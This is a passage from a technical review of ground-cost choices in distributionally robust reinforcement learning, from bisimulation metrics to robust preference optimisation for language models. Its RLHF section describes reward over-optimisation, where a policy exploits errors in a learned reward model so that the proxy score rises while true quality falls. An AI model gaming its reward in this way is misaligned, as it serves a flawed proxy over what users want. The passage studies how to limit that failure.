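Zhu and colleagues point out that methods which estimate $W_1$ with a neural network usually enforce the Lipschitz condition through Euclidean gradients. These methods therefore use Euclidean geometry even if nobody chose it. Yan and colleagues (2024) avoid this with an imitation method that works with the transport plan directly, which lets them use a learned cost based on which states the agent can reach. Bobrin and colleagues (2024) learn features whose squared distance estimates the number of steps between two states.

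All of these costs come from the analyst's existing model of the dynamics. If the real fence has a gap that the model omits, the true route to the cliff is shorter than the computed one, so the transition ball is too small where the model is wrong.

### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric ignores physical distance. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states afterwards. "Similar states" has to mean close under the same metric, so the definition is a fixed-point equation:

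$$d(s, s') = \max_a \left\{ (1 - \gamma)\, |R(s, a) - R(s', a)| + \gamma\, W_1^{d}(p_{s,a},\, p_{s',a}) \right\},$$

where $p_{s,a}$ is again the distribution of the next state and $W_1^d$ uses $d$ as its ground cost. Starting from $d = 0$ and applying the right side repeatedly converges to the only solution, for the same reason that value iteration converges.

Suppose a delivery robot has a single action and $\gamma = 0.5$. Once it reaches the dock or the ditch, it stays there, earning 1 per step at the dock and nothing in the ditch. From a tiled path, where it earns nothing, it reaches the dock with probability 80% and the ditch with probability 20%. From a gravel path, the probabilities are 60% and 40%.

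The first round compares only immediate rewards, so the distance between each path and the ditch is 0. In the second round, matching the two paths' next-state distributions requires moving 0.2 of the probability between the dock and the ditch, which were 0.5 apart after the first round. The new distance between the paths is therefore $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$.

| Pair of states | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit | Difference in value |
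|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock and ditch | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Dock and tiled path | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Tiled path and ditch | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Tiled path and gravel path | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The last two columns illustrate the main property of the metric. For optimal values,

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \frac{d(s, s')}{1 - \gamma}.$$

To prove it, run value iteration and the metric iteration side by side, both starting from zero. Suppose the bound holds after some round, so that the current values are $1/(1 - \gamma)$-Lipschitz under the current metric. In the next round, the values of two states can differ by at most the largest reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the difference in expected next value. By the Lipschitz bound, this is at most

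$$\max_a \left\{ |R(s, a) - R(s', a)| + \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\, W_1^{d}(p_{s,a},\, p_{s',a}) \right\},$$

which is the new distance divided by $1 - \gamma$. The bound therefore holds in every round and in the limit.

States with equal values can still be far apart. If we add a ledge where the robot earns 0.8 and then falls into the ditch, the ledge has the same value as the tiled path, 0.8. The distance between them is also 0.8, because their rewards and next states both differ. Two states at distance zero always have the same value, so an analyst can merge them. Merging also satisfies Blanchet and Murthy's condition that the cost be positive between different points.

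Using this metric as the ground cost of a transition ball removes the need to estimate a Lipschitz constant. The opponent can lower the expected next value by at most $\delta/(1 - \gamma)$. But the metric is slow to compute. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each round requires solving about five million transport problems, although Zhu and colleagues note that entropic smoothing makes each one faster to solve. Because the metric takes a maximum over actions, it also separates states that differ only in the effect of an action that no sensible policy would take.

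### Costs from value functions and learned features

A learned simulator can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose an action really leads to A, which has value 10. One simulator wrongly puts 10% of the probability at the cliff, which has value 0, and another wrongly puts 10% at B, which has value 9.5. On the original line, these errors have transport costs of 0.2 and 0.8, so the first simulator looks four times as good. But the planner's error in expected value is 1.0 with the first simulator and 0.05 with the second.

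Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning in 2017 to address this problem. They train the simulator $\hat{p}$ to minimise the largest squared error in expected value over a class $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions:

$$\sup_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{p}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}[V] \right|^2.$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every $C$-Lipschitz function, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality makes this equal to $C^2\, W_1(p, \hat{p})^2$. Minimizing $W_1$ then also minimizes the error for the worst value function in the class. For a smaller class, $C^2 W_1^2$ is only an upper bound. Zhu and colleagues stress that bounded rewards alone do not make a value function Lipschitz.

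The smallest useful class contains one value function, and the matching ground cost is $|V(s) - V(s')|$. The two simulators then have costs of 1.0 and 0.05, consistent with their effects on the planner.

Röpke and colleagues (2025) use such a cost in OT-MDPs, which learn a compressed model of the environment. The model replaces each observation with a short vector and predicts how the vector changes. Training minimises a transport cost between real trajectories and trajectories in the compressed model. An earlier version from 2023 reconstructed the observation from the vector and measured its distance from the original. The newer method can compare estimated values instead, so an error in the colour of a wall adds nothing to the transport cost if the colour does not affect the value. Röpke and colleagues also give conditions on the cost under which the compressed model preserves rewards and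 transitions in the sense of bisimulation.

A value-based cost has a serious drawback for robust decisions. Under $|V(s) - V(s')|$, each unit of expected value that the opponent removes uses one unit of the radius. With a radius of 0.2, the worst case is 9.8 for A and 9.3 for B. Every action loses 0.2 unless it already leads to nearly the worst state, so the robust agent generally makes the same choice as an ordinary agent. Weighting errors by harm makes sense when training a simulator, which should be most accurate where errors do the most harm. But a transition ball should contain the errors that could plausibly happen, however harmful they are, and a value-based cost leaves out harmful errors because they use more of the radius.

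The value function also comes from a model that may be wrong. Suppose the agent has never seen anything fall off the cliff and estimates the cliff's value at 9.9. Moving 10% of the probability from A to the cliff then costs 0.01 instead of 1.0, so training would do little to correct this error. A bisimulation metric has a unique solution despite its circular definition, but takes its rewards and transitions from the same faulty model.

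Analysts can reduce the problem by using several value functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$ and setting the cost to $\max_k |V_k(s) - V_k(s')|$. Each $V_k$ is 1-Lipschitz under this cost. If just one of them comes from a hazard map that gives the cliff a value of 0, the cost between A and the cliff is at least 10. This helps only with hazards that the map includes.

### Trajectories and the order of time

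One way to compare two trajectories is to treat each as a bag of equally weighted states, which ignores the order in which the states occur. If an expert moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a learner moves through 3, 2, 1 and 0, the transport cost between them is zero.

TemporalOT (Fu et al., 2024) accounts for some of the temporal order in two ways. It compares short windows of consecutive observations instead of single ones, and it matches step $i$ of one trajectory only with steps $i - k$ to $i + k$ of the other. If we compare single positions for the reversed trajectory, the average cost is 2 with $k = 0$ and 1.5 with $k = 1$. A larger $k$ tolerates greater differences in speed but also allows more false matches.

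Couplings between random processes raise a subtler problem because they can use information about the future. In one warehouse, one of two doors, at positions 1 and −1, is about to open. A sensor reads 0.01 before the door at 1 opens and −0.01 before the door at −1 opens. In a second warehouse, the sensor always reads 0, and each door opens half the time. A robot reads the sensor and picks a door, earning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. It can earn 1 every time in the first warehouse but only 0 on average in the second.

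An ordinary coupling pairs trajectories in which the same door opens, so the two warehouses are only 0.01 apart. But this way of pairing the sensor readings depends on which door will later open in the second warehouse. A causal coupling rules this out because each point of one path can depend on the other path only up to that time. If the rule applies in both directions, the coupling is bicausal. Under a bicausal coupling, the doors match only half the time, and the distance between the warehouses rises to 1.01.

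For Markov chains, Markovian couplings satisfy this rule in a simple way. They pair the next states $x'$ and $y'$ using only the current states $x$ and $y$. The least discounted cost then satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$D(x, y) = c(x, y) + \gamma \min_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim \kappa}[D(x', y')],$$

where $\kappa$ ranges over the couplings of the two next-state distributions. If there is a single action and $c(x, y) = (1 - \gamma)|R(x) - R(y)|$, this is the bisimulation equation. Zhu and colleagues credit Calo and colleagues (2024) with using the connection to compute such distances efficiently.

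Unlike a single ball around the distribution of whole trajectories, transition balls already account for the order of events, because the opponent changes one next-state distribution at a time. This difference matters when an agent can act on early signals, though it didn't for the insurer's ruin probability, since the insurer made no decisions along the way.

### Does the transport plan matter?

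When an agent has demonstrations but no reward, a common approach is to reward states that resemble the expert's. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) tests whether this requires optimal transport by comparing transport plans with two simpler rules. One rewards a state for being close to the nearest expert state, regardless of when that state occurs. The other divides the expert's trajectory into segments and compares the agent's state only with the segment for the same stage of the task.

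The table gives average scores with two learning algorithms on nine simulated walking and running datasets, where the agent learns from stored data and a score of 100 is roughly expert level. It also gives average success on nine robot-arm tasks, where the agent has to explore for itself.

| Source of reward | Stored data, IQL | Stored data, tuned ReBRAC | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport plan | 73.5 | 83.6 | 44% |
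| Transport plan with time window | 77.3 | 84.3 | 50% |
| Nearest expert state in segment | 78.7 | 84.3 | 46% |
| Nearest expert state | 75.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| True task reward | 78.8 | 88.5 | 21% |

With stored data and a well-tuned algorithm, the four rules perform almost equally well. However, Dong and colleagues reported the best settings they found for each rule, and someone without a task reward could not have identified those settings. The rules that ignore time also got worse as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20.

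On the arm tasks, Dong and colleagues conclude that time order is essential and the way of measuring closeness is secondary. Their results only partly support this. The plain transport plan ignores time order and still succeeds 44% of the time, while the nearest-state rule never succeeds. The transport plan probably does better because it has to match every expert state. If the expert moves from 0 to 3 and the learner stays at 0, the learner's average distance to the nearest expert state is zero, which is a perfect score under the nearest-state rule, but the transport cost is 1.5. Adding smoothing to the segment rule raises its success rate to 49%, close to the best transport method, so a fixed matching in time can provide most of the transport plan's benefit.

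All four rules use the same cosine distance between raw states. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simple matching can replace an optimal one, but it does not test how much the ground cost matters. Zhu and colleagues say that experiments separating the effects of the matching and the ground cost are still missing. They suggest distances in learned features as a reasonable first choice for world models, and the geometry of the environment for robust control, but do not present either as a proven default.

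### A cost for a city

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) vary the ground cost in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*. They control 1,000 electric taxis in a simulator built from New York trip records, which divides the city into hexagonal cells. Their transport ball contains shifts in demand and travel times, and the cost applies to those scenarios rather than to the taxis' states or actions. The cost is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix combines each feature's inverse variance with a term for the map.

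| Version | Net profit over seven test days |
|---|---|
| Map-based cost | \$1.22 million |
| No robustness | \$1.18 million |
| Identity matrix as the cost | \$1.14 million |
| Map-based cost, no optimiser to enforce feasible actions | \$0.66 million |

A poorly chosen cost seems to have been worse than no robustness. But the comparison used a radius of 0.3 for both costs, and the same radius allows different sets of shifts under different costs, so the identity version might have done better with another radius. The optimiser that turns the policy's proposals into feasible actions mattered far more than the ground cost.

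Nguyen and colleagues argue that demand is more likely to move to a neighbouring cell than to a distant one, but their map-based cost may penalise the neighbouring move more. Their map term builds on the graph Laplacian, which in its ordinary form adds up the squared differences between the changes in adjacent cells. Each cell has six neighbours, so with this form the term is 14 when one unit of demand moves to a neighbouring cell, compared with 12 for a move across the city. The term does favour increases that cover a whole area, because it is 10 if demand rises by 1 in two adjacent cells and 12 if the two cells are far apart.

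### When closeness misleads

Learned features can cause the same kind of mistake, with no formula to check. Suppose a delivery robot measures the distance between states using features of its camera images. A dry floor and an icy floor look almost the same, so moving probability between them has a very low cost, and even a small transition ball includes ice. But if the robot's value function uses the same features, it gives both floors almost the same value. The worst case then includes ice but not the harm it causes, and a larger radius does not help. Engineers could reveal the problem by driving the robot over both floors and comparing the results. They could fix it by adding a measurement that separates the floors, such as wheel slip, to both the cost and the value function.

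Even an accurate distance to logged data does not measure safety. Suppose a drone's log contains flights that pass a tree 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right. Flying straight ahead hits the tree but is only 1 metre from the nearest logged action. Passing 3 metres to the left is safe but is 2 metres from the nearest logged action. A penalty on distance from the log therefore penalises the crash less than the safe path.

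The Lipschitz bound is still correct here. If a crash costs 100 and the reward falls by that much within a metre, then $L$ is at least 100, and the bound allows a loss of 100 for a move of 1 metre. The bound is large because $L$ is large, even though the distance is small. Zhu and colleagues likewise use the value estimate to judge whether a nearby action is good, but value estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the log. If engineers know where the tree is, they can measure each action's distance to failure, as in the braking example. The straight path has a distance to failure of zero, however close the path is to the data.

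## Shifts in human preferences and errors in reward models

Language models raise the same problem of choosing a ground cost, with text in place of states and actions. Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt $x$ and two responses, and pick the one they prefer. The usual model of their choices, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, gives each response $y$ a reward $R(x, y)$ and sets

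$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of choices favour the response with the higher reward. A second neural network, the reward model, learns $R$ from the comparisons. The developer then trains the language model, as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage.

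Users' preferences may differ from those of the people whose comparisons were used to train the reward model, which is a distribution shift. The learned reward may also be wrong, and hard optimisation makes the error worse because it favours responses whose scores are too high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the reward used for training kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model peaked and then fell.

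### A ball around the preference data

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address the first problem. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The best policy for the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}$, so the policy itself reveals the reward gap between two responses:

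$$m_\theta = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right].$$

If the annotator preferred $y_1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$. Training raises the margin $m_\theta$ by making the preferred response more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

Each record $z$ consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions of records within a Wasserstein radius $r$ of the data. Computing that worst case exactly is impractical for a large model, so Xu and colleagues use the small-radius approximation from the section on training, which adds $r$ times the root mean square length of the loss's gradient with respect to $z$ to the average loss.

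The theorem that Xu and colleagues cite for this step assumes that the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is reasonable for sampling error, but users with different values do not become more like the annotators as the dataset grows. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues tune the coefficient over values from 0.005 to 100.

### What a change of preference costs

Xu and colleagues illustrate the shift with the example of someone who asks for advice about stress at work. One response is sympathetic and the other gives practical tips. The annotators mostly prefer the sympathetic response, while the users mostly prefer the tips. The prompt and responses are the same for both groups, so only the preference label changes.

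The transport cost of changing a label determines whether the ball contains a shift in preferences. Changing the label of a record with margin $m$ raises its loss from $-\log \sigma(m)$ to $-\log \sigma(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$. If every record has a margin of 4, changing a label has a transport cost of 1 and the transport budget is 0.05, then the opponent can change 5% of the labels, which raises the average loss from 0.02 to 0.22. When margins vary, the opponent changes the labels with the largest margins first. Protecting a reward model against changed preferences therefore means avoiding very large margins.

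Because text is discrete, a gradient penalty on it needs a continuous representation, such as embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents words. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings is the size of the margin gradient multiplied by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the penalty hardly affects the confident records, whose loss rises most when a label changes. An embedding distance is better suited to shifts in which users ask the same questions in other words, or in another dialect, and want the same answers.

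The usual objection to KL divergence, that it can be infinite, is weak for changed preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has some chance of being preferred, so a population with different preferences can have a finite KL divergence from the annotators. If 20% of annotators and 50% of users prefer the practical tips, the divergence for that pair is about 0.22. There is also no useful distance between the two labels, as with the blood groups in the first section.

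KLDPO, the KL version by Xu and colleagues, gives record $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is the record's loss and $\tau$ is a temperature. This can raise the influence of annotators who disagreed with the majority, but it cannot add an opinion that nobody in the data expressed. It also gives more weight to mistaken labels, which tend to have high losses. At $\tau = 1$, a record whose loss is higher by 0.1 gets about 11% more weight. At $\tau = 0.005$, which Xu and colleagues use for their larger models, it gets about 500 million times the weight, so training concentrates on the hardest comparisons.

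### How much preference data the guarantee needs

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $\theta^W$ be the parameter that minimises the worst-case loss around the true data distribution, and $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

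$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^W \rVert^2 \le \frac{K}{\kappa\lambda} \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $K = -\log \sigma(-4\beta B)$, $\kappa = \beta^2 \sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B)$, and $B$ is the largest allowed length of $\theta$. The constant $\lambda$ measures how much the two responses' features differ in the direction where they differ least, and the same lower limit has to hold for every distribution in the ball. A large ball can easily violate this, because it may contain distributions in which the paired responses are nearly identical.

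The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO, where the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 10$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the squared error is about $1.2 \text{ million}/\sqrt{n}$. The squared distance between two parameter vectors of length at most 10 is never more than 400, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 9.5 million comparisons.

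*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) improves on these rates. It builds on REBEL, which fits the policy by regression so that changes in its log-probabilities match the difference in reward between two responses. Replacing the logistic loss with a squared error removes the factor $\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B)$ that made the bound above so large. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ with smaller constants for Wasserstein, KL and chi-square balls. A finer analysis gives $n^{-1/2}$, which they show WDPO and KLDPO can also reach.

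Sahu and Wells prove that no choice of radius can both keep the true data distribution inside the ball and achieve the faster rate, $n^{-1/2}$, in every case. A radius that guarantees coverage slows the worst-case rate to $n^{-1/4}$, while one that shrinks fast enough for $n^{-1/2}$ eventually leaves the true distribution outside. The faster rate therefore applies to training that is nearly non-robust. Both rates measure how quickly an estimate approaches the best robust parameter, not how well that parameter performs on a new population.

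### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues first train the small language model GPT-2 on simulated preferences for text that mixes anger and fear, with most of the weight on fear. A classifier scores the emotions. As the evaluation puts more weight on anger, the reward of ordinary DPO falls considerably, while WDPO and KLDPO stay stable and do better. In a second experiment, they train a Llama model with one billion parameters on pairs of objectives from the reward model ArmoRM. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, including scores not used in training.

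The third test uses ArmoRM's overall score for training and evaluates general skills. The table shows results on three of the six benchmarks, in per cent. For the smallest model, it uses the DPO run with early stopping. Where there were two settings, it uses the better instruction-following result.

| Model size and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
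|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 |
| 1B, WDPO | 52 | 9 | 34 |
| 1B, KLDPO | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| 3B, WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| 8B, KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 36 |

KLDPO improves instruction following more than WDPO does. Xu and colleagues did not run WDPO on the largest model because its extra gradient computation required too much compute. The 8B model trained with DPO does worse at mathematics than the 3B one, which suggests that standard DPO damaged the larger model. Some of the robust methods' advantage may come from limiting that damage, which other forms of regularisation might also do.

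The emotion test is the closest to a real change in preferences, because the evaluation rewards something that the training labels mostly did not. But in all three experiments the preferences came from classifiers or reward models. None of the experiments used one group of people's preferences for training and another's for testing, so the size of the shift between real populations and the radius needed to cover it are still unknown.

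### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet study the second problem, errors in the learned reward. For a fixed prompt, they treat the rewards of all $n$ possible responses as one vector. The baseline is the reward model's vector $\hat R$, and the ground cost between two vectors is their $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in their scores. This cost does not depend on how similar the texts are. Expected reward depends only on the mean of the reward distribution, so the transport ball reduces to the set of vectors within $\ell_1$ distance $\delta$ of $\hat R$.

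Ordinary DRO would choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$, that worst case is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \delta \max_i \pi_i,$$

because the opponent spends its whole budget on lowering the score of the most likely response. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same vector. Under the $\ell_1$ cost it equals

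$$\delta + \max_i \left\{ \hat R_i - \delta \pi_i \right\} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R].$$

Here the opponent can do the most harm by raising the score of a single response that already scores well but that the policy gives too little probability.

Suppose the reward model gives three responses scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the budget is 1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
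|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Best worst-case regret | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The policy with the best worst-case reward splits its probability equally between the first two responses, although the reward model scores the first higher. The regret policy still gives the first more probability. In its solution, which Wang and colleagues call water-filling, every response below the top one gets probability $(\hat R_i - t)/\delta$ if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, here 0.4, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. A larger budget lowers the threshold and gives more responses nonzero probability, until the policy approaches equal probability for every possible response. Almost all of a language model's possible responses are gibberish, so a very large budget is useless.

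Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy if the reward model ranks every response correctly. But in that case the highest-scoring response is the best one, and a policy that always chose it would earn even more. The theorem shows why DRO can be too cautious, but its assumption rules out the errors that make robustness necessary.

The $\ell_1$ cost seems a poor match for the way reward models err. Overrating a thousand long answers by 0.1 each uses the same budget as overrating one answer by 100, because the errors add up to 100 in both cases, but a shared bias is much more plausible than one huge mistake. Under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest error, the shared bias would have size 0.1.

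For regret, the choice of norm only rescales the budget. Wang and colleagues show that the worst-case regret under the maximum norm equals the $\ell_1$ value with twice the budget, so an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2 also protects against errors of up to 0.1 on every response at once. This is because regret compares the policy with one alternative, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. For worst-case reward, by contrast, the choice of norm changes which policy is best. Under the maximum norm, the opponent lowers every score by $\delta$, which reduces the reward of all policies equally, so DRO goes back to choosing the highest score. DRO's poor performance is therefore partly a result of the ground cost.

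### A bonus for neglected responses

No algorithm can list all possible responses, so Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a change in the training reward. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To each score they add the bonus

$$\delta\, \frac{\exp\big((\hat R_i - \delta \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\hat R_j - \delta \pi_j)/\tau\big)},$$

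which is larger for responses with a high score and a low probability. Whole responses have minuscule probabilities, so the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1 within each group of 16. With a rescaled budget of 40 and $\tau = 2$, a response with 5% of the group's probability gets about 20 times the bonus of an equally good one with 20%.

In the best-performing version, the budget also grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data. The training objective itself has no KL penalty.

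The main experiment trains a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model, which Wang and colleagues call "gold", stands in for what people want and agrees with the training reward on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows how much each method improves on the initial model when the method's gold score peaks, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gold score | Training reward at that point |
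|---|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ordinary DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both regret versions clearly beat DRO, which supports the argument that DRO is too cautious. Their advantage over non-robust training is smaller and depends on the version, since the simpler one does worse than GRPO and PPO. Over-optimisation is more severe with a weaker training reward, which agrees with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. At 95.2% agreement, the methods perform similarly because there is little error to correct.

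Wang and colleagues used the gold model to judge the results, but also to label the 20,000 comparisons on which they tuned the training reward, to set the initial budget and to choose other settings. They also used it to find the peak, so a developer without such a model would not know when to stop. They searched 20 combinations of settings for the winning version but ran DRO with a fixed budget. A policy that scores well on a second reward model may still exploit errors that the two models share, so a test with human judges would be much stronger evidence.

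### Transport penalties between policies

Optimal transport can also replace the KL penalty that keeps a trained model close to its reference. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model naming the animal in a picture of a small cat. The reference model outputs "cat", one new policy outputs "kitten", and another outputs "table". KL divergence treats both changes as replacing one token (a word or part of a word) with another, and doesn't account for "kitten" being closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is.

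The penalty compares the two models' next-token distributions, using the distance between token embeddings as the ground cost. An added entropy term allows the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method, to compute the transport cost. Duality then gives each token a value, called its dual potential, and training subtracts $\beta$ times the chosen token's value from the reward. To save time, the algorithm considers only the 128 most likely tokens from each model plus the chosen token, groups the rest together, and allows moves only between near neighbours. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

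With GPT-4 as the judge, responses from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way beat those from the KL version 61% of the time on summaries and 62% on dialogue. A seven-billion-parameter model won 53% of the time on summaries. Na and colleagues used 50 prompts in each of five rounds, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the larger model's result could be due to chance.

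The two penalties are closely correlated (0.92). The transport penalty tracks similarity of meaning somewhat better than the other, but its correlation with a standard measure of that similarity is only 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue. As with the drone's distance to its logged flights, a small embedding distance can have large consequences. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, or "can" to "can't", may be a short move between tokens but reverse the advice.

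Related methods also use transport to keep one model near another, but none computes a worst case over an ambiguity set. *ENIGMA* (2025) penalises transport between the internal states of the current model and those of a frozen reference, and also applies a KL limit to each step. *WASD* (2026) reuses Na and colleagues' token costs to train a small model to imitate a large one. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a transport cost for policies that control robots.

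The same is true of two methods that use transport to rank distributions of scores. AOT, which Melnyk and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises the whole distribution of rewards instead of only its mean. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which uses a one-sided ground cost to favour policies whose harm scores are lower than the reference model's across the distribution. RAD can reduce rare but severe harms that an average hides, but it offers no bound if the prompts change or the harm model is wrong.
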